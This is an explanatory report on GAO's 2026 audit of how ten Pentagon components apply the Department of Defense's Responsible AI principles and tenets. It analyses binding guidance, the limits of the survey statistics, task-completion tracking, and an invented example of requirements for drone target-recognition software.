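# How Unevenly Pentagon Components Apply Responsible AI Principles: GAO's 2026 Findings

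## The principles, the guidance and the organisations that must apply them

The US Department of Defense (DOD), also called the Pentagon and, in its own recent documents, the Department of War, has had written principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked ten parts of the department how they apply the resulting guidance in one AI project each, and reported in October 2026 that they apply it unevenly. Most had taken at least first steps, but four of the ten officials who answered said their project's requirements did not align with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

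GAO audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. It can recommend changes or suggest that Congress order them, but it cannot compel an agency to act. Senators called for this review in Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied a bill for the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. They wanted GAO to examine how DOD implements and oversees its own responsible AI guidance. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO published the results on October 14 in a question-and-answer report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

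DOD has issued several guidance documents, and some are much more binding than others. A project that falls short of one may or may not have breached a requirement, depending on the document.

### The five principles

DOD uses "AI" broadly, for machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. Its AI Ethical Principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired at the time. The Board held public listening sessions, ran exercises with DOD leaders and drew on 13 meetings of an informal working group that included representatives of partner countries. In October 2019 it proposed principles that would help "guide, inform, and inculcate" ethical use. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five of them in February 2020, and the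 Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of that month, gives their wording. In substance:

- Responsible: DOD's people use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain answerable for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
- Traceable: the staff concerned have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how people build and operate it, with methods, data sources and design documents that an auditor could inspect.
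- Reliable: every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for the whole of its life.
- Governable: engineers design each system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, with a means of disengaging or switching off a deployed system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

The principles cover combat and non-combat functions and add to the law that already binds DOD: the Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the statutes on the armed forces), the law of war and existing treaties. They give general direction but don't specify how much judgement is "appropriate" or how much bias may remain after "deliberate steps", so a tester could not fail a missile on those words alone. Reliability comes closest to being checkable, because a team has to write down what its system is for before it can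 test the system against that use.

### The six tenets

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and so the department's second-ranking official, reaffirmed the principles and set out how DOD would put them into practice, an approach it calls Responsible AI. In the Department of Defense's 2021 memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, Hicks extended the principles to AI "of any scale", in weapons and in business software, and listed six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out:

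- Governance: DOD sets up structures and processes for oversight and accountability, both within each component and across the department, and backs them with clear policies and incentives.
- Warfighter trust: the department trains the people who will use AI, and builds a framework for testing that takes in real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- AI product and acquisition lifecycle: DOD develops tools, policies and guidance that carry Responsible AI through the whole course of developing and buying a product, by way of systems engineering and risk management.
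- Requirements validation: Responsible AI goes into all applicable AI requirements, the written statements of what a system must do, including the joint ones that a senior body called the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: DOD works with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and promotes international norms that rest on shared values.
- AI workforce: the department recruits, trains, equips and keeps people who know how to apply Responsible AI.

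Most of the principles describe an AI system and the people around it, while the tenets mainly describe an institution, including its oversight bodies, training courses, purchasing paperwork and dealings with allies. By testing its software hard and building in an off switch, a team could therefore go a long way towards meeting the reliable and governable principles and still have nothing about Responsible AI in its requirements. Another team could write exemplary requirements for a system that nobody has tested properly. GAO's survey question about requirements concerned alignment with the tenets, so the four officials who reported no alignment were describing what their projects had on paper, and their answers don't show how well the systems work.

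### From tenets to assigned tasks

These broad tenets had to be turned into tasks for named offices. Hicks gave that work to a new Responsible AI Working Council, made up of colonel-level officers and their civilian equivalents from across the department, and set a 150-day deadline for the final plan, which fell in late October 2021. The plan, called the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), came out in June 2022, about eight months late.

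The Pathway defined the tenets further and listed 64 tasks, which DOD calls "lines of effort", grouped by tenet and assigned to DOD organisations and offices. Many are meant to produce the tools, processes and resources that a team would need to build the principles into each stage of an AI system's life. Officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the department completed was for components to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, who would then help with the rest. Bot Mutiny reports that 29 of the 64 remained incomplete as of April 2026.

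DOD argued for the Pathway partly on the grounds that it should speed up adoption, since people hesitate to use AI they do not trust. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, points out that Hicks also rejected the idea that DOD could achieve Responsible AI with one ethics review before a purchase or a box to tick before fielding. That position is sensible, but it makes auditing harder. If the work is supposed to continue throughout a project's life, no single document or date will show whether it has been done, and a project in its early stages may have little to show even if its team is doing the work properly.

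In November 2023, DOD replaced its 2018 AI strategy with the Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy. The new strategy supports Responsible AI mainly through data governance, on the view that better-managed data yields better analysis. Components are to carry it out according to their missions, the relevant laws and their "self-assessed maturity levels", so a component that rates itself a beginner can presumably do less than one that rates itself advanced and still comply. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth emphasised speed and told officials to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

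### Components, use cases and the office at the centre

A component is a part of DOD with its own leadership, such as a military service, a defense agency or a combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a field like cyberspace). GAO surveyed ten components. Five are military services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Space Force and Air Force), two are commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command), and three are agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency). The ten differ greatly in size and in what they would use AI for.

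GAO asked each of these organisations about one use case, a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, rather than about its AI in general. GAO gives the example of Maven, which DOD started in 2017 as a flagship AI project. Maven's software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. Military commands use the results to locate objects and point analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The ten use cases in the survey included automatic target recognition, in which software detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited human direction.

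As of February 2026, DOD had counted 378 AI use cases. Officials thought the true total was probably higher because they were relying on available data and still looking for more, EconoTimes reports. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had found that DOD's inventory of AI projects at the time left out classified activities, which officials said they would address in later phases.

Officials describe the division of responsibility for all these projects as a federated approach. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which also refers to the officer's office) leads AI policy for the whole department and provides the guidance on Responsible AI, which the components carry out. Under the Pathway, the components must also find their own resources, staff and expertise for their share of the tasks.

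Three units inside the CDAO's office share the central work. The Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and for removing policy barriers. The Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy or revise existing policy, and it uses interagency "sandboxes" in which officials check a use case against current policy for gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department and share them. This work does not include running or funding the projects.

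Some unevenness follows from this design. Ten organisations that each find their own people and judge their own maturity will progress at different rates, even if all of them take the guidance seriously. Differences between them are therefore weak evidence of neglect by themselves. Stronger evidence would be a project that lacked something every project should have, whatever the size or stage of the organisation that owns it, but finding such a gap requires knowing what those common requirements are.

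The office coordinating the principles and the tenets, and its place in the department, have also changed since 2020. In 2020 and 2021 the coordinator was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, established in 2018. DOD dissolved it in 2022 and the CDAO took over its role. Under guidance from December 2021 the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, putting one more official between the CDAO and the deputy secretary. The military services have their own chains of command and do not answer to the CDAO, so its influence over them probably depends a good deal on whose authority backs its guidance. The 2025 move may have weakened that influence, though GAO's account of the reorganisation does not measure any such effect.

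### Which documents bind

DOD's standing rules are directives and instructions, but it issued both the principles and the tenets as memoranda. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the 2021 document is only a memo and "not a department instruction". Czyz described it as something the department "has signaled that should be implemented".

That description fits how the memorandum works in practice, but the text is slightly stronger. Hicks wrote to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of the agencies that the department "will implement" Responsible AI according to the tenets. From a deputy secretary, that reads like an order. But the tasks with deadlines are naming the working council's members, training them, and having them write the Pathway and some reports. A project manager could read the whole memorandum without learning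 what to produce, by when, or what would happen if they didn't.

An official who told GAO that a project's requirements did not align with the tenets was reporting a gap between the project and what the department's leaders had said they wanted. That alone does not show that the project broke a law or standing rule. The Pathway goes further than the tenets by assigning tasks to particular offices, so an office that leaves its task undone has failed to complete an assignment. Even then, most of the failure would lie with the office that was supposed to provide a tool or policy for everyone, rather than with the project team that had to work without it.

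In 2022 GAO recommended that DOD issue guidance defining the roles of the services and other organisations that work together on AI, and DOD agreed. It issued a directive chartering the CDAO in November 2024 and planned to follow it with a "capstone" directive on the components' responsibilities. By August 2025 the second directive had not been issued, and the charter also needed revising because of the reorganisation. A year later officials were still coordinating both and estimated that they would finish by April 2027, five years after the recommendation. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that the CDAO's delays in producing its policy and implementation plan had left the rest of DOD without a clear picture of the CDAO's responsibilities and had led to confusion between the CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer.

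Congress has placed a firmer obligation on the Secretary. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Courtney notes that the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and "principles for the ethical use of AI". The framework would affect an individual project only once it existed and DOD applied it.

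For weapons, a standing directive makes the principles mandatory. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with" both the five principles and the Pathway. The directive also requires the services to provide for monitoring, so that they notice when a change in a weapon's design or surroundings means it needs new testing. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding.

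It is less clear what that requires in detail. The Pathway is largely a list of tasks for offices, and it is hard to say what would make a missile consistent with such a list. DOD evidently saw the difficulty, because the directive also requires the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. Until a project has such requirements, even the binding version of the principles leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs it.

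The directive is also limited in scope, excluding cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It would probably cover target recognition software built into an armed drone, but would appear not to cover software that sorts surveillance footage for analysts, as Maven does. The boundary is disputed; Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The same answer to GAO's survey could therefore mean that one project may have breached a directive while another did not follow a memorandum. The totals of four and three cover all ten projects and do not separate these cases.

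## What GAO measured and how far the evidence reaches

GAO's findings rest on a survey of ten components about one AI use case each, interviews with officials, and the CDAO's own record of which Pathway tasks DOD had finished. The finding that four projects lacked aligned requirements comes from the survey. The total of 378 use cases comes from the interviews, as does most of what GAO reports about the working council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The count of 29 unfinished tasks comes from the CDAO's record. Of the three sources, the survey is the weakest basis for statements about the department as a whole, although it produced the most quotable numbers.

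### The survey

The ten components were the five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The two commands each specialise in a type of operation, so GAO has no survey answers from regional commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East, although these are probably among the heaviest users of software that finds targets.

The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes, and GAO's case summaries reflect information current through March 2026. The totals are presumably still based on the original survey answers, so they were fourteen months old when GAO published them. Some projects were at an early stage, and a team that had no monitoring plan in July 2025 could well have written one since.

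The survey's timing may have made the answers worse than they would have been a year earlier or later. Respondents answered during the last weeks of the working council's long gap, when components had lost their usual forum for comparing notes. They also answered about five months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy. NPR discusses the survey alongside that strategy and the autonomous warfare command Hegseth announced in September 2026. Both are relevant to what happens next, but neither can have caused the gaps officials described in 2025.

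### Officials describing their own projects

Officials involved in building the systems answered GAO's questionnaire, so the evidence is self-reported. Their answers can't establish whether the software performs as intended, or whether an oversight body described in a guidance document has ever stopped anything.

People tend to describe their own work generously, so the unfavourable answers are more believable than the favourable ones. An official gains little by telling Congress's auditors that a project's requirements do not align with what the department's leaders asked for, but can truthfully report having "taken steps" after drafting a policy and holding two meetings. However, officials also told GAO that better access to expertise on the guidelines would help them, and a team that wants more staff has some reason to point out what it lacks. That motive is probably weak, since the audit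 took two years and came with no promise of money.

Honest misunderstanding may be a bigger source of error. The requirements for a target recognition project might set a minimum accuracy, call for tests at night and in fog, and give the operator a way to switch the software off. Those requirements cover much of the reliable and governable principles, but an official who searches them for the words "Responsible AI" would find nothing and might answer that they do not align with the tenets. An official on a weaker project might read the tenets loosely and answer that its requirements do align because one mentions risk management. DOD had no common standard of alignment, so some of the unevenness among the ten may come from how they read the question.

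The respondents were builders, who should know their requirements well but may know much less about what happens after they hand a system over to its users. In some of the three cases where officials did not know about monitoring, another office may already have had a plan. Their not knowing would still be a problem, since builders have to design a system so that someone can monitor it, but a smaller one than having no plan.

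### What ten use cases can show about 378

GAO describes the survey as "nongeneralizable", which in audit language means that nobody should use the results to estimate how common something is among the projects GAO did not ask about. Even under better conditions, the ten answers would reveal little about those projects.

GAO's survey covered ten of the 378 use cases that CDAO officials had counted, or 2.6%. The true fraction is probably lower, because the officials thought the department had more; if it had 500, the survey covered 2%. Most federal agencies have to submit an inventory of their AI use cases, but DOD is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI at twelve agencies. The exemption may help explain why the total is still uncertain.

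Ten cases are very few, and that matters more than the small fraction of the total they represent. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases it includes and hardly at all on their share of the population, which is why pollsters can get usable results from a thousand voters in a country of hundreds of millions.

If GAO had drawn its ten use cases at random and found four without aligned requirements, the best estimate for the department would be 40%, but such a small sample would leave wide uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%, or from about 46 to 279 of the 378 known use cases. If the true share were 12%, about one random sample in forty would still include four or more such projects, and if it were 74%, about one in forty would include four or fewer. The result would therefore be compatible with a problem confined to a small minority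 of the Pentagon's AI projects or one affecting most of them.

The other totals are no more precise. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its use case, but even that result, in a random sample, would be consistent with no such step in up to 31% of use cases. GAO would have needed a random sample of around 75 to get the estimate for requirements to within about ten percentage points.

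GAO did not choose the ten use cases at random, which is a more serious problem because no formula corrects for it. The auditors took one use case from each of ten selected components, so a component with eighty AI projects would count the same as one with eight. The total of four in ten is therefore closer to a share of components than a share of projects.

The choice of use cases could also bias the result in either direction. If a component put forward a project it was proud of, the rest of its work would look better than it is. Choosing prominent or risky projects, such as target recognition and agentic AI, could make the rest look worse than it is if simpler office software meets the guidance more easily. But it could also make the rest look better, since prominent projects usually get more lawyers and testers. These effects may partly cancel out, but there is no good reason to assume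 that they do.

Without any assumption about sampling, the answers, taken at face value, show only that at least four of the 378 use cases, or about 1%, had requirements that did not align with the tenets. If the other six projects did have aligned requirements, at most 372 use cases lacked them. The actual number could be anywhere between those limits.

Some conclusions don't need a representative sample, though. Hicks wrote in 2021 that the department "will implement" Responsible AI, and a few exceptions are enough to show that four years later it had not done so everywhere. Because each use case came from a different component, the four unfavourable answers on requirements came from four separately led organisations, so one badly run office can't explain them. Comparing the ten use cases directly also supports the main finding, that components apply the guidance unevenly. It would be a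 strange coincidence if the only ten use cases GAO asked about differed in this way while the other 368 were all alike.

### How the press described the answers

NPR reported that, by officials' own account, the Pentagon is building weapons and projects that "don't always closely adhere" to its guidelines for AI. That is a reasonable inference from the survey, but it goes further than the officials' answers. They told GAO whether their requirements aligned with the tenets, whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs, and whether their office had identified risks in operating it. The answers about requirements cover only what is written down, while "adhere" suggests something about how the team, and perhaps the weapon, behaves.

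The word also makes the three "don't know" answers sound like admissions that monitoring won't take place, when the officials said only that they didn't know whether it would. NPR gives the exact answers further down, along with GAO's finding that most projects had taken at least initial steps, so readers who finish the story get a fairer picture than those who stop at the headline.

EconoTimes and NPR word the result on requirements differently. NPR's version, that the requirements "weren't" aligned, could include projects with a partial match. EconoTimes reports that four respondents said no requirements for their use case matched the tenets. On that reading, the four projects had nothing about Responsible AI in their requirements, and some of the other six might have had very little, since a project with one matching requirement out of fifty would have counted as favourable.

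NPR refers to ten "weapons and tools", and its photo caption describes three of the surveyed projects as including weapons, for counter-camouflage and for target recognition. GAO uses the neutral term "use case". Target recognition software can be part of a missile or run on an analyst's computer. The survey found four projects out of line with the principles. Their type is unspecified, so some may be weapons, but the survey did not establish that all four are.

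Other outlets built their stories on different evidence. In Defense News, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) emphasised unfilled jobs in the office that supports Responsible AI, and Bot Mutiny led with the council that had stopped meeting. These problems are less dramatic than misbehaving weapons, but the evidence for them is firmer. An official who runs an office knows how many people work there, and an auditor can check whether the council has a charter by asking to see it.

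GAO similarly left survey counts out of the four key takeaways at the front of its report. There it says that the CDAO faces "collaboration and workforce challenges", and both of its recommendations to DOD address those challenges. Neither recommendation depends on whether the share of projects with unaligned requirements is 12% or 74%.

Interviews give little idea of how widespread a problem is. Officials from four components told GAO that during the council's gap they had run into difficulties that collaboration could have eased. Their accounts are good evidence that the gap caused problems and useful evidence of what kind, but they do not show how serious those problems were. Nor do they show whether components that said nothing had coped well or had just not been trying to do much.

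### Finished tasks as a measure of progress

The CDAO's record is the only evidence that covers the whole department and does not depend on a sample. In April 2026, nearly four years after DOD published the plan, it showed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as incomplete, which leaves 35 (54.7%) finished.

DOD had expected to be much further along. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the department's Strategic Management Plan for fiscal 2025 set completion targets of 56%, 76% and 84% for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. A federal fiscal year ends on September 30. In terms of tasks, the comparison looks like this:

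| Date | Share of the 64 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target for September 2024 | 56% | 36 |
| Target for September 2025 | 76% | 49 |
| Recorded in April 2026 | 54.7% | 35 |
| Target for September 2026 | 84% | 54 |

In April 2026, DOD was still one task short of its September 2024 target and 14 short of its September 2025 target. Bureaucracy Times points out that the April figure was taken partway through fiscal 2026, so it does not prove that DOD missed that year's target. But to meet that target, DOD would have had to finish 19 more tasks in about half a year, at more than four times its average pace since June 2022.

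One snapshot also can't show when the work slowed. DOD may have come close to its target in 2024 and then finished almost nothing over the following eighteen months, which would suggest that something went wrong around the end of 2024, when the working council stopped meeting. Or it may have missed the target badly and made slow progress throughout, which would suggest that the plan was too ambitious from the start.

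The percentage counts all 64 tasks equally, although they differ greatly in size. A component could name its Responsible AI lead, one of the earliest tasks, in an afternoon by adding a title to somebody's job, while building a tool that tests a model under realistic conditions takes far more work. Organisations usually do the easy things first, so the 54.7% of tasks completed probably represent less than 54.7% of the work. However, "incomplete" can mean that a task is nearly done, or that officials have quietly dropped it because it no longer suits the department's plans.

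Even a perfect score would not show whether the systems follow the principles. For example, *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*, an article FCW published in 2022 when the Pathway came out, says the plan asked the Responsible AI leads to report "exemplary" use cases, best practices and failure modes. That task is finished once the leads send in their reports. But exemplary projects are by design unrepresentative of ordinary ones, and a list of failure modes protects nobody until engineers on another project read it and change something.

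Most of the Pathway's tasks have the same limitation, because many steps separate them from a deployed system. Suppose the CDAO publishes a tool for finding bias in target recognition software. A component has to hear about it and get it running on its own networks. A project team has to find time to use it, understand what it finds, and persuade a contractor to fix the fault. Then the fix has to work in the field. The CDAO can mark its task as complete once it publishes the tool. The components are responsible for nearly all the later steps, and a count of Pathway tasks includes those steps only where the plan assigned them.

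According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO had been tracking whether offices completed individual activities but had not developed metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. DOD has often described its own progress in similar terms. In a 2024 statement on AI risk management, it gave examples of how it "remains at the forefront of responsible AI adoption", including publishing the principles and the Pathway and keeping a toolkit up to date. This is real work, but it consists of things DOD released and doesn't show how fielded systems perform.

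Counting finished tasks is a sensible way to track a programme in its first year or two, because a tool has to exist before anyone can use it. The count is also easy to keep and hard to dispute. Counting alone is harder to justify later. By 2026 the department had finished 35 tasks, enough to start checking whether any of them had made a difference to the projects they were meant to help.

The idea of measuring more than completion was not new, either. Hicks's 2021 memorandum called for a plan of actions "with corresponding metrics, and timelines", as reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. That wording attaches the metrics to the actions, so a completion rate arguably satisfies it, though such a rate is not very useful. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for how its council and the components would create "strategic performance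 measures" for the department's AI goals. That recommendation concerned AI in general. The January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, also directs the department to use metrics that assess what new AI capabilities do for the mission. Such metrics could show that a system finds targets faster without showing how often it finds the wrong ones in conditions its builders never tested.

DOD could use better measures, such as the share of deployed systems that have passed tests within their stated uses, the share with a named person who monitors their outputs, or the time between a drop in a system's accuracy and when someone notices it. Each corresponds fairly closely to the reliable, traceable or governable principle. Components could game all of them, for example by naming a monitor who never looks at the data, and secrecy would limit what DOD could publish. They would still be more informative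 than the number of finished tasks. If the CDAO had collected such figures for all 378 known use cases, GAO could have audited them and reported shares of that total instead of relying on what ten officials knew about ten projects.

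## Whether the principles appear in the requirements for weapons and other projects

Contractors build a system to its requirements, and testers check it against them, so GAO's survey question about requirements bears more directly on the finished product than its questions about policies and committees. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", GAO's wording as quoted by NPR.

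### From a military need to a contract

In defence purchasing, a requirement usually starts with a military user who lacks something, such as a way to find vehicles under trees. Staff in the user's service write the need down as a list of capabilities, often with a minimum value for each. The programme office managing the purchase turns the list into a specification and includes it in a contract. The contractor prices and builds the system to that specification. Testers base most of their test plan on the same list, and officials compare the results with it when deciding whether to field the system.

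A principle left off the list can drop out at any of these steps, even if nobody objects to it. A bidder who plans to keep full records of its training data has to charge for the work, and may lose to a cheaper rival if the contract doesn't require records. If the government asks for them after signing, the contractor can fairly bill for them as extra work. Testers have limited days on the range and tend to use them to check requirements the programme will be held to.

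A project whose requirements do not mention Responsible AI may still face demanding tests, because independent testers sometimes try a weapon in conditions that nobody specified. General safety and cybersecurity rules also apply to most military systems, but these older rules are less likely to help with problems specific to machine learning, such as where the training images came from.

The Pathway states that the Department of Defense's commitment to lawful and ethical behaviour must apply to testing and procuring AI as well as using it. The tenet on requirements relied partly on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which then approved many of the services' larger requirements. In August 2025, within a week of the survey's close, Hegseth ordered the council to stop approving the services' own requirements. Each service now has more responsibility for checking that its requirements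 reflect the tenets.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on AI provisions in the yearly defence law, describes a section of the fiscal 2026 act that orders DOD to write a security framework for AI. DOD must then amend its purchasing regulations, or do something similar, so that the resulting practices apply to contractors. By contrast, Hicks's 2021 memorandum called for tools, policies and guidance but changed no purchasing rule. Under the memorandum alone, the tenets apply to a contractor only if somebody on the project writes them into the contract.

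### The projects in the survey

The ten projects use AI to identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, among other tasks, according to NPR. Most of these uses are familiar to DOD. GAO reported in December 2023 that the department's AI for combat largely focused on recognising targets, advising operators on the battlefield and giving uncrewed systems more autonomy, according to DefenseScoop. The agentic AI in the 2025 survey is the clearest addition.

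Of the three projects that NPR described as including weapons, one was for counter-camouflage and two were for target recognition. NPR did not say which components own them, how far along they were or how their officials answered. Bot Mutiny lists the ten components but does not match them to projects. These accounts give only the general nature of each task, but that is enough to show what its requirements would have to cover.

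Counter-camouflage software looks for things an enemy has hidden with paint, netting or foliage. One common approach uses sensors that record many more bands of light than the eye can see, because green paint and green leaves reflect infrared differently. But a single pixel may cover several materials, which can hide objects and make identification less accurate, especially on cluttered coasts. Naval Aviation News (2026) describes CHROMA, a Naval Research Laboratory project on this problem, in which researchers measured painted metal panels, rocks and minerals to give AI known reference points. A requirement that gave a single accuracy figure and did not mention coasts would not account for this loss of accuracy. The enemy can also change the paint, so software that once met its requirement might later fall short.

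Automatic target recognition software compares what a sensor picks up with patterns learned from earlier examples. The consequences of a mistake depend on where the software runs. An analyst who sees a tractor labelled as a tank can discard the alert, but if a missile's software makes the same mistake in the last seconds of flight, there may be no chance to correct it. Two projects that use automatic target recognition could therefore reasonably have very different requirements.

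At least one of the four projects without aligned requirements was not one of the three that NPR pictured. If the type of project had no bearing on the answers, there would be a five-in-six chance that the four also included at least one of those three.

### An invented example: finding armoured vehicles from a drone

The project in this example and the figures in its requirements are invented. A service wants software for a reconnaissance drone that carries a daylight camera and an infrared sensor. The software will flag armoured vehicles and send each image to an analyst, who decides what to do.

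The reliable principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within them. A weak requirement would be "the software shall be reliable and accurate". A slightly better one would be that the software find at least 85% of vehicles overall, but an average can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose the test includes 900 vehicles in desert and 100 in woodland, and the software finds 95% of those in desert and 40% of those in woodland. It passes with 89.5% overall, although it misses most of the vehicles in woodland.

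The team therefore writes a separate requirement for each combination of terrain and sensor:

| Conditions | Sensor | Minimum share of vehicles found | Maximum false alarms per 100 sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, day | Daylight camera | 95% | 2 |
| Desert, night | Infrared | 90% | 4 |
| Woodland, day | Daylight camera | 80% | 5 |
| Town, day | Daylight camera | 85% | 10 |
| Woodland or town, night | Infrared | Not approved for use | Not approved for use |

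The last row is also a requirement. In those conditions, the software must turn off its alerts and show the analyst the reason, and testers can check that it does.

False alarms need their own limit because targets are rare. If the drone searches 1,000 square kilometres of desert that contain ten armoured vehicles, software that only just meets the requirement will find nine or ten of them and raise 20 false alarms. About two in three alerts will be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable when an analyst looks at every image, but it would be far too high for firing automatically, so the requirements also state that the software may only send alerts to an analyst. Anyone who later wants to connect it to a weapon will need new requirements and tests.

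Testers then have to decide how much evidence is enough. Finding 59 out of 59 vehicles would show with 95% confidence that the software finds at least 95% of vehicles in the desert by day. If it missed one, the test would need 93 vehicles. The vehicles have to be reasonably independent cases, since 59 pictures of the same parked tank would prove very little. Even a program that really finds 97% of vehicles would pass the 59-vehicle test only about one time in six. With 311 vehicles and nine misses allowed, its chance of passing would be slightly better than even.

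The other rows of the table also need tests. Precise requirements cost money, and a programme manager with a tight schedule has a reason to prefer a vague term such as "reliable".

The traceable principle asks for staff who understand the technology and for methods, data sources and documents that an auditor can inspect. In this project it becomes four requirements:

- For every training image, the contractor records the sensor, place and date, who labelled it, and DOD's right to use it.
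- For every version of the software, the contractor keeps the exact set of training images, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.
- An auditor picks 30 alerts at random from the drone's log. Within two working days, the contractor must trace at least 29 of them to a software version and its training set.
- Before using the software, each analyst passes a short exam on where it works, where it doesn't and how often its alerts are wrong.

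An auditor could fail the project on any of these. The first two have to be in the original contract, because a company that has not kept records cannot easily recreate them, and one that has may consider them its property. In a separate review of federal AI purchases, GAO gave contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of practices that agencies could share through a common online repository. Officials at DOD and three other agencies said they were not prepared to share such lessons, because their policies did not require them to collect any. A team that wanted clauses like these might have to write them from scratch even if another office already had good ones.

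Even good requirements leave people with hard choices. The 80% figure for woodland allows the software to miss one vehicle in five. That could be acceptable to a commander who wants a rough idea of where an armoured brigade is heading, but not to one who needs to know that a road is clear. Because the table states the figure, people can see the choice and challenge it before the drone flies.

### Why four officials might have reported no match

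The least worrying explanation is that some of the projects had few requirements of any kind. A laboratory prototype may have a research goal and a budget but no formal list of what it must do, so its official could truthfully answer that no requirements matched the tenets. Czyz told NPR that some of the ten projects were at early stages, which gives this explanation some support, but did not say that these were the same as the four. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because requirements are cheapest to add at the start of a project, and a commander who likes a prototype may want to use it before anyone has written a proper list.

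Other teams may have bought a finished commercial product. The company would already have chosen the training data and decided which errors to tolerate, and the team's requirements might cover little more than licence numbers and security levels. At least one surveyed component, the Air Force, complained about opaque vendor models. In 2023 GAO found that DOD had issued no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, though some of its resources reflected factors that private companies consider when they buy it. HSToday quotes GAO's warning that without such guidance DOD might pay for technologies that "do not consistently address the unique challenges associated with AI".

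Buying off the shelf makes only some requirements harder to impose. A buyer can check much of a product's reliability by running it on the buyer's own images, and can refuse to pay if it misses too much. Traceability is harder to require because the buyer can't reconstruct training records that the seller won't hand over.

Some projects may also meet the principles under other names, as the drone project does without mentioning Responsible AI. An essay republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) criticises DOD for describing the AI it wants in general terms, with no sign of department-wide metrics, but adds that individual programmes sometimes have excellent ones. Weapons programmes seem most likely to have such metrics, since their testers were recording hits and misses long before DOD had AI principles.

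That explanation works better for some principles than for others. Engineers will measure misses and build an off switch for their own reasons, but they are much less likely to record who labelled each training image or compare error rates for different groups of people unless asked. A project that met the reliable and governable principles by habit could easily include nothing on the traceable or equitable ones.

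Finally, some of the four may have neglected the tenets. All ten components had taken at least one step on governance, so none had ignored the memorandum entirely. But headquarters can set up an oversight board while a project team keeps using its old requirements. Ignorance seems a more likely cause than defiance, because officials told GAO they could apply the guidance better if they had more access to people who knew it.

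The early-stage explanation has the best support, though a mixture of causes is more likely than any single one. GAO or DOD could settle the question without much work by checking which principles each of the four sets of requirements covers, under whatever name. If the principles are there under other names, the projects need little more than better labels. Otherwise, testers may have no requirements on these principles to test the system against.

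### The rules that bind weapons in any case

A weapon must satisfy other rules whether or not its requirements mention the tenets. The main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which DOD last rewrote in January 2023. Basumallik and colleagues treated it as current policy in July 2026, when drafts of the next defence act also contained provisions on autonomous weapons.

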